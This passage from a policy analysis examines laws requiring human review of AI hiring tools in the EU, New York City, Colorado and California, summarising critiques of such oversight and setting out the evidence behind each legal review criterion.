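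The EU's AI Act has the widest reach on paper. It covers both recruitment and selection, and its design requirements protect everyone the system evaluates. It also requires employers to inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Read literally, this could require notifying thousands of people after a single search, and regulators will have to clarify whether it does. The Act's right to an explanation applies only to decisions that significantly affect the person, as does Article 22 of the GDPR. Someone left off a slate can ask LinkedIn for their personal data, but has no reason to ask about a search they don't know about.

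New York City has the clearest official guidance on candidates who have not applied. Under that guidance, the audit and notice requirements do not apply when an employer uses a tool to scan a CV database or contact potential candidates who have not applied. The group of workers in the Workday case also consists of applicants.

A right to review can do little for people who never learn that a search missed them. Lawmakers could instead require the company running the search to test how many suitable people the search misses, and from which groups. Colorado's law requires developers to tell employers about a tool's known limitations, but a developer that has never measured these omissions has little to disclose about them.

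### The argument that oversight rules protect the tools

The best-known case against relying on such rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that required or encouraged people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies end up legitimising faulty or controversial tools. A government can buy an unreliable tool, promise that an official will check it, and blame the official when it fails.

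Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm. Private employers have no comparable public process, but they could still be required to show that their recruiters catch the tool's mistakes before relying on them for oversight.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that a person may be there not only to correct errors but also to treat someone with dignity, take responsibility or slow a process down. They accept that people often oversee machines badly, and want lawmakers to specify the person's role and provide what it needs. Having a manager explain a rejection to an applicant may be worthwhile even if it never changes a decision, but that would not justify telling the applicant that the manager protects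 them from errors.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, addresses the same weakness by proposing institutions that do not depend on trusting the overseer, for example through collective decisions and limited terms. An employer might apply this by having a second person check a sample of each recruiter's reviews.

Green's criticism applies more strongly to California's test than to Colorado's. California's rules do not cover a tool with a qualifying reviewer, however inaccurate the tool is. Colorado's presumption makes it harder for an employer to benefit from a reviewer who does nothing, but the employer can rebut it with evidence of how its reviewers worked, without showing that they catch any mistakes.

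The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to an October draft of Colorado's rules on automated decision-making. The draft presumed that an AI's output had influenced a decision if the decision maker had seen the output and the decision agreed with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on the Chamber's behalf that this confuses correlation with causation and penalises accuracy, because the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool. Employers would then have less reason to pay for human review.

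The point about correlation is correct. Suppose a recruiter who never looks at the tool's output is right 80% of the time, the tool is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 68% of cases and both wrong in 3%, so they will agree 71% of the time even though the tool has no influence on the recruiter. The Chamber wanted the state to drop agreement as a trigger and look instead at the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent work. In the text that Staney quotes, the presumption no longer depends on agreement, so it also covers decisions that go against the tool's advice. The evidence an employer uses to rebut the presumption can include the factors the Chamber preferred.

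The Chamber also asked the state to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people. This is reasonable for a rule such as "must have a work permit", which a person could apply in the same way. It is less reasonable for "must have a match score of at least 70", because the AI generates the scores that determine who meets the threshold, even though a person set it.

By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged Colorado to strengthen its rules. EPIC counsel Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on 26 October.

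Research on reviewers supports putting the burden of proof on employers. The Joint Research Centre's experiment and Surati and colleagues' interviews both suggest that people are poor judges of how much AI influences them. If the law accepted a recruiter's sincere statement that the score made no difference, it would be relying on something recruiters do not know. Records of what recruiters read, and when, are better evidence, though employers have to pay to keep them.

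### The evidence behind each legal criterion

Most of the criteria lawmakers have chosen for human review sound sensible. Researchers have tested some of them in hiring, usually in short experiments, and have not tested others at all.

| Criterion | Where it appears | Evidence that it improves decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent analysis of other information | Colorado, California, GDPR guidelines | Moderate in theory. It helps when reviewers know something the tool does not, but people often combine information worse than a formula does. |
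| Enough time | Colorado | Weak. In CV screening, removing a 60-second limit barely changed how often people resisted wrong advice. |
| Authority to change the decision | All except New York City | None from experiments. Without it a reviewer cannot correct anything, but having it does not make the corrections right. |
| Expertise or competence | Colorado, AI Act, GDPR guidelines | Mixed. Experienced recruiters may have gained more from a flawed tool in Dell'Acqua's experiment, but wrong advice also misled HR employees. |
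| Understanding the tool's output | Colorado's later review, California, AI Act | Weak. Explanations mostly did not improve HR managers' understanding or help people to catch errors. |
| Awareness of automation bias | AI Act | Weak. A warning about errors made people check more in *Check the box!*, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. |
| A decision against the AI's output | Colorado | None. The number of overrides does not show whether they were right. |
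| A later review without AI | Colorado | None on accuracy. A manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' opinion of the employer. |

Human review cannot work unless the reviewer has authority, so the lack of experiments on authority matters less than it does for the other criteria. Reviewers also need some minimum amount of time, since nobody can analyse a CV in two seconds, but the evidence does not show how much is enough.

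None of these laws requires an employer to measure how often its reviewers override wrong recommendations and how often they override right ones. An employer could estimate both rates by planting errors, as described earlier, and offer the results as evidence in Colorado, along with its records of reviewers' time and authority. A test in which a recruiter caught 15 of 20 planted errors and wrongly overrode one of 20 good recommendations would be much better evidence that the review works than a log showing a minute spent on every CV.
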